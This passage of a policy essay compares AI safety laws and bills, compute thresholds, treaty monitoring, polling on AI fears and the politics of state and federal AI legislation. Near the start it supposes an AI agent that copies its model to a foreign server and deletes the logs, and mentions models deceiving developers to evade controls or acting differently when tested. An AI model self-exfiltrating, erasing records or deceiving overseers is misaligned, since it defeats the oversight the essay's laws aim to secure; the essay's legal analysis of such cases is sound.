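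The FRONTIER Act would add outside scrutiny but not stop the training. Another federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would put the government in charge of testing. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Tarn would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying the model, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule. Releasing the model for anyone to download would count as deploying it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so Tarn could not avoid the tests by giving the model away.

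Under Sanders and Casar's bill, Tarn would have to stop training at once, whatever the test results. After the pause, it would need to have its plan accepted and the finished model approved. If the department decided the model could modify its own functions, it might order Tarn to remove that ability or disable the model.

Suppose one of Tarn's agents copies the model to a rented server abroad and deletes the logs. Staff find the copy two days later, and nobody has been hurt. California law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tarn's lawyers could dispute whether either condition was met. The European code requires signatories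 to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and it expressly includes a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. Tarn might therefore have to report the escape to the European authorities but not to California's, whose law would apply more clearly if the escaped copy had injured somebody.

### Measuring an ability before it exists

Capability thresholds are a sound basis for regulation, since the danger comes from what a model can do. But Sanders and Casar would require developers to submit a plan before development, when there is no trained model to test and they can only forecast what it will be able to do. Researchers forecast a model's average error much better than its particular skills.

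Testing during training helps, but it can't rule out rare successes at dangerous tasks. If a model fails at such a task in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%, and a company running 10,000 such agents a day would then see about 100 successes a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts, and even at that rate the company would have a 63% chance of at least one success on any given day.

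The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Users may later give the model better tools, more time or a team of copies, which may let it do things it could not do in the test. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If the danger begins at 60%, regulators can leave a margin by starting a safety duty at 40%. A wider margin delays more models that would have been harmless.

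Rules that apply only at release also miss the risks of internal use. A model that can automate AI research or break out of a computer is already dangerous inside the company, perhaps months before any customer sees it. SB 53 addresses this by requiring reports on internal use, and Sanders and Casar's pause addresses it by stopping training.

### Computing power as a stand-in

The main advantage of computing thresholds over tests of ability is that a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, and officials can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they run. For example, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a data centre with 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It passes 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29.

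But the same amount of computing power produces better models every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt increasingly capable models.

This has already happened. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula used for Tarn, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 and which roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models on several tests of mathematics and programming. A developer can also train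 a small model to imitate a large one, or run a small model for longer on each question, and neither method adds much to the training total.

Computing thresholds also cover models that are fairly harmless. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause would begin. The bill would not pause all AI, as Casar rightly says, but it would pause much more than efforts to build superintelligence.

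LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, considers computing thresholds effective but recommends combining them with other tools and having a capable body update them. The EU's law does some of this. The Commission can change the threshold, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and officials can designate a smaller model that does. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the secretary could change the threshold alone, which would be much faster but would give one political appointee a great deal of power over an industry.

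### Rules that stop at the border

A law can reach a foreign company through its customers, suppliers or staff. An American developer that wants European customers has to comply with EU law wherever it trains its models. Fines and the loss of a market do little to deter a foreign army, or a group that only wants the model for itself. American prison sentences can be enforced only against people whom American police can arrest or another country will extradite. Once someone has published a model's files, no regulator can recall every copy.

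Chips are easier to control, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and data centres are hard to hide. Sanders and Casar's bill would make export controls part of American policy against superintelligence abroad. Sanders had already tried to slow AI in March 2026 with a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026).

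A worldwide rule would need much stricter inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause, and require international monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

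The limit is set this low to make cheating slow. Under the same assumptions about chips, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred hidden clusters of that size could do it in 18 days if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would lose time sending data to one another, though better methods keep reducing that loss. The limit would also have to fall as training becomes more efficient, and inspectors would eventually be looking for equipment that a university department might own.

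No country has adopted the treaty, and an American pause would begin before any agreement with China existed. The sponsors think a country that has paused can ask others to do the same without hypocrisy, while their critics think pausing first would give up its best leverage in negotiations. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has asked for a narrower agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors who had learned to check a safety standard could later check a pause, and each government would learn how much access the other would allow.

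## Whether concern changes the law

Worry about AI can change the law only if worried people want regulation and legislatures pass it. Surveys give fairly good, though mostly correlational, evidence that worried people want regulation. Legislatures act on that wish much less reliably, and the resulting laws usually concern something other than AI that surpasses human intelligence.

### From fear to support for rules

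In the summer of 2023, 1,099 American adults filled in an online questionnaire about AI. Four statements measured perceived risk: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations. Other statements measured support for slowing AI down and for bans, including one on AI smarter than humans. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used regression to estimate how support changes with perceived risk among people of similar age, sex, income, politics and trust in institutions.

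Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale), support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher (roughly 0.8 points on the same scale) and support for bans was 0.59 higher (roughly 1.0 point). Background characteristics explained only 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, companies and AI itself raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. With these factors accounted for, political orientation made almost no difference.

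None of this shows that fear causes the support. Someone may call AI dangerous and want to ban it because they dislike technology companies. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which could inflate the link because agreement counted as fear in all four risk statements and as support in all three statements about bans. One of the statements about slowing AI opposed regulation, which offsets some of that tendency and may partly explain why fear was less strongly linked to support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes. Their measure of fear also covers much more than extinction, the risk statement respondents agreed with least.

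In a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people for the German government, about 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. They report that fear of AI becoming uncontrollable explains 87.7% of the variance in views on whether the EU's planned rules were strict enough, but only 0.4% of the variance in support for having legal requirements.

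The 87.7% is hard to square with the paper's own figures. The measure it uses is

S = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y),

which is how much the average answer Y shifts with the level of fear X, divided by the total variation in the answers. Among people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48% called the rules not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed that they had this fear. That is a large difference, but the groups still overlap so much that fear can account for only about a tenth of the variation, however one scores the answers.

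The contrast between the two results still holds. The network's probabilities imply that support for having legal requirements rises only from about 88% among the least fearful to 91% among the most fearful. When nearly everyone already wants rules, fear mostly affects how strict people want them to be. The network's arrows don't prove causation, and the influence could run the other way, since people may fear uncontrollable AI because they think the rules are weak.

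Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and chose one from each. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

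The proposals that mentioned safety were chosen at random, so the safety aim itself caused the 12-point gap. But respondents' fear of AI was not randomized, so the stronger preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found among people who saw AI as risky is again only a correlation. They also found a weaker preference among people with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes most legislators.

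An experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), which Bullock and colleagues cite, comes closest to testing whether fear of AI causes support for regulation. Presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. A researcher could run the same experiment with a scenario about losing control of AI.

| Study | Respondents | What it shows about cause |
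|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | 1,099 Americans, 2023 | Fear and support for limits go together; cause untested |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | 1,506 Germans, 2023 | Fear goes with wanting stricter rules; cause untested |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries, 2025 | A safety aim causes people to prefer a proposal; the role of fear is correlational |

### The same worry and different remedies

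Democratic and Republican state legislators reported similar levels of concern about AI's social and ethical risks in the 2021–22 survey described earlier, but they disagreed about what to do. Jacobson and colleagues found that 67% of the Democrats and 38% of the Republicans favoured hard governance. Most Republicans (53%) preferred soft governance, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less supportive of building the government's own AI expertise.

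The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so even if it were random, the 29-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points. A gap almost certainly existed among legislators like those who replied, but it may have been much smaller or larger than 29 points.

The parties also differed on which uses of AI were dangerous. About half of each party thought the risks of personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so, and for police use of AI, 51% and 18%. A general question about AI's risks doesn't reveal these disagreements, which emerge once a bill covers a particular use.

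### Four cases in three states

Jacobson and colleagues also used votes, testimony and debates from 2019 to 2022 to study how four early AI measures became law. The Illinois case has two stages.

| Measure | Main requirement | Problem that dominated the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to documents about how it works | Transparency, after a dispute over racial bias | Unanimous |
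| Illinois 2019, AI that reviews video job interviews | Notify applicants and get their consent | Transparency and privacy | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, amendment on hiring | Report applicants' race and ethnicity if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance pricing | Insurers test their own systems and report | Racial discrimination | Party line |
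| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Pause new purchases by police and public schools | Several, including racial bias | Democrats and some Republicans |

In Idaho, the argument for a single bill shifted from bias to transparency. The bill concerned the risk-assessment software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is likely to flee or reoffend before trial. The original version would have required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents called it a "solution in search of a problem", and a lobbyist for defence lawyers said the existing bail system was more obviously unfair because it favoured people with money. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued that whatever people thought about bias, they needed to "see inside the black box". The bill narrowly passed its committee, and it passed the legislature unanimously after he dropped the requirement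 to prove the absence of bias.

The bill's most energetic supporter was the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when software lets more defendants go home without paying bail. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and testified for it. The first American law of its kind therefore owed a good deal to an industry's fear of losing customers. The coalition also got a hearing from Republicans who might have resisted a civil rights group.

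In Illinois, both parties supported requiring employers to tell job applicants about AI and ask for their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring employers to report applicants' race, even though it had no means of enforcement. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for major exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Every legislator voted with their party.

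The content of the bills changed along with the argument, so we can't conclude that the word "transparency" wins more votes than the words "racial bias". Idaho's final bill required less than the original, and notifying an applicant is cheaper than collecting statistics. Republicans may have objected to the burden as much as to the subject.

Colorado's facial recognition law is hard to explain by framing alone. It was fairly strict and its supporters discussed racial bias, yet some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. It limited the government rather than private firms. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of whom worked for Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only measures that became law, so their cases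 can't show how often partisan arguments killed a bill.

### Choosing the policy field

Political scientists call the legislators, officials, lobbyists and experts who regularly deal with one subject a *policy subsystem*. Criminal justice and education each have one, with their own practices and disputes. A new issue such as AI could belong to several. Jacobson and colleagues use the term *subsystem shopping* for placing a new issue in the field where it has the best chance of success. This differs from the older idea of *venue shopping*, which means choosing an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

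Supporters of the Colorado facial recognition bill had it cover schools as well as the police, which made the debate less about policing. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm that the state had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hearing about the lawsuit interested legislators who had opposed the bill, and it moved the discussion from criminal justice to the government's use of technology.

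Child safety is currently a promising area for AI legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, a federal bill on age checks and responsible behaviour for chatbots, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). A bill presented as protection for teenagers can win support from legislators who would not vote for a new AI regulator.

Campaigners against superintelligence can also choose how to frame the issue. ControlAI's British statement cites national and global security, which politicians of any party can support. Sanders presents the issue partly as a struggle with billionaires, which appeals to his own side and gives Republicans a reason to withhold support. His bill also proposes a ban, the strictest tool available. If the state cases are a guide, requiring reports of AI systems escaping control should attract both parties more easily than a ban, and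 the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both.

### What legislatures pass

American states produce a great many AI bills, and the counts differ because trackers include different things.

| Tracker and period | What it counts | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | State bills related to AI | 634 | 99 (16%) |
| MultiState, 2025 | State bills related to AI | 1,208 | 144 (12%) |
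| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Bills that could affect private AI development or use | 210 | 20, including some awaiting signature (about 9%) |
| New York University, 2025 | State AI laws | Not given | 159 |
| New York University, to July 1, 2026 | State AI laws | Not given | 109 |

The first two rows come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The number of bills almost doubled in a year, but the number of laws rose by less than half. The narrower count comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), and the university's figures come from Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

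Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, so the number of bills is a better measure of attention than of commitment. In 2025, New York considered 76 bills in the five most common subject areas and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter, according to AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. Many bills also place no obligation on industry, including 685 of the 980 on a national list in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025).

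The subjects of the bills are some distance from the fear that AI will surpass people. University of Florida's Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) found these to be the five most common:

- government use and oversight of AI: 223 bills
- consumer protection: 113
- transparency and labelling: 91
- child safety: 72
- biometrics and deepfakes: 64

In the narrower set of bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked, frontier and foundation models (large general-purpose models) accounted for 2.9% of the subjects and AI safety for 5.4%, compared with 14.6% for government use and 9.6% for employment. In 2026, legislators focused more on chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen of those bills became law.

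The 2.9% figure may understate how far legislators have responded to the 73% of Americans who worry that AI threatens human survival, because a count of bills gives one state's deepfake law the same weight as California's SB 53, which covers some of the most powerful AI companies in the world. One good frontier law in a large state may do more than thirty copies in small ones. Engine also describes an Illinois bill that would require disclosure similar to California's and New York's and add compulsory outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the bill, saying that a few large states can set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

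Many voters worry more about misuse or jobs than about AI escaping human control, so a legislature that passes chatbot and employment laws isn't ignoring those voters. Chatbot laws also address harms that legislators have already heard testimony about.

### Why Congress has done so little

Congress has passed very few of the dozens of AI bills its members have introduced. The American law firm FKKS names the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as a notable exception. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. There are five common explanations for why it has passed so few AI bills, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a useful check on each.

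In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the midterms, while 84% said so of the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. Nearly three-quarters of those in the Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, but a voter can have a clear preference on an issue that won't decide their vote. A legislator who delays an AI bill therefore risks little. Still, Congress can act on issues that won't decide most people's votes. Abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) scored about the same as AI, and Congress hardly ignores them. It also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though few voters can have ranked intimate deepfakes among their main concerns at the time.

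Party control probably matters more for strict rules than for reporting duties. Republicans have led both houses of Congress for the past two years and have mostly tried to support innovation, the Associated Press reports. Their voters also care less about AI, with 34% calling it very important to their vote, compared with 54% of Democratic voters. But Congress also passed no law on frontier AI in 2023 or 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. According to research that Jacobson and colleagues cite, single-party control of state government does not appear to explain which states adopt AI laws.

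Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) describes two rival interest groups. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Opponents of regulation have the easier task because a bill must pass both houses and survive a possible veto, and they can stop it at any of these stages. Access to a few members may be enough to weaken a bill. The same advantage helped supporters of regulation in 2025, when the Senate rejected a proposed freeze on state AI laws.

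**Executive opposition.** President Trump can veto a bill, and few members of Congress will spend months on one they expect him to kill. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) notes that his order against state AI laws can also discourage legislatures from acting. The order's effect on the number of state laws seems modest. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, 10% fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025, and the order is only one possible reason for the drop. It may have weakened the content of laws, as in Colorado, more than it reduced their number.

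Members of Congress who want to act still disagree about what to pass. The Associated Press reports that the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", but that there is no agreement on which to include or whether the law should override state rules. The White House framework, published in March, asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, but none of these requests addresses losing control of AI.

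The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed under the same president, the same Republican majorities and the same Senate rules. It addressed harm to sympathetic victims, offered a remedy that was easy to understand and had Trump's support. Executive opposition and doubt about remedies therefore seem to be the more important obstacles to a frontier AI law, with lobbying making both worse. One law is weak evidence, and the platforms had far less to lose from removing images than AI companies would from a licensing system.

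### What the midterms can and can't show

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and several had campaigned against technology companies and data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Greg Casar, who called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

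The economy is a simpler explanation for the result than concern about AI. When CBS News (2026) asked voters for their most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Trump's approval stood at 38% in early exit polls, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their choice for the House. An unpopular president's party usually loses seats in a midterm.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans who opposed a data centre in their area still voted Republican. Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but that doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. In the Quinnipiac poll, 85% of Democrats opposed them, compared with 55% of Republicans.

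*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late-September poll of 1,000 registered voters. In the poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollster defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The poll measured opinions about the technology, not their effect on voting, so the headline goes further than the poll does.

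The spending groups' records are equally hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit reported, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. Both groups also largely withdrew from direct support in general elections, according to Miller and colleagues, so November's results reflect their choice of candidates more than the effect of their money.

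The most watched contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future had made Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, its first target. In November 2025, Weigel (2025) judged in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attention had helped him. Leading the Future then spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The result is hard to explain if either money or fear of AI decides these races, because the side backing Bores spent more and he was the best-known champion of that fear, yet he lost among Democrats.

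A better test would compare districts where candidates campaigned on AI with similar districts where they didn't, or survey the same voters before and after they saw an advertisement about it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The election may still change the law, because it changed who sits in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats. The election may also have changed what other members believe about voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to be "much more frightened" of angering voters than of the industry's money. They could act on that belief even if they are wrong about why the Democrats won. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect, but he still came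 out in favour of state AI regulation.
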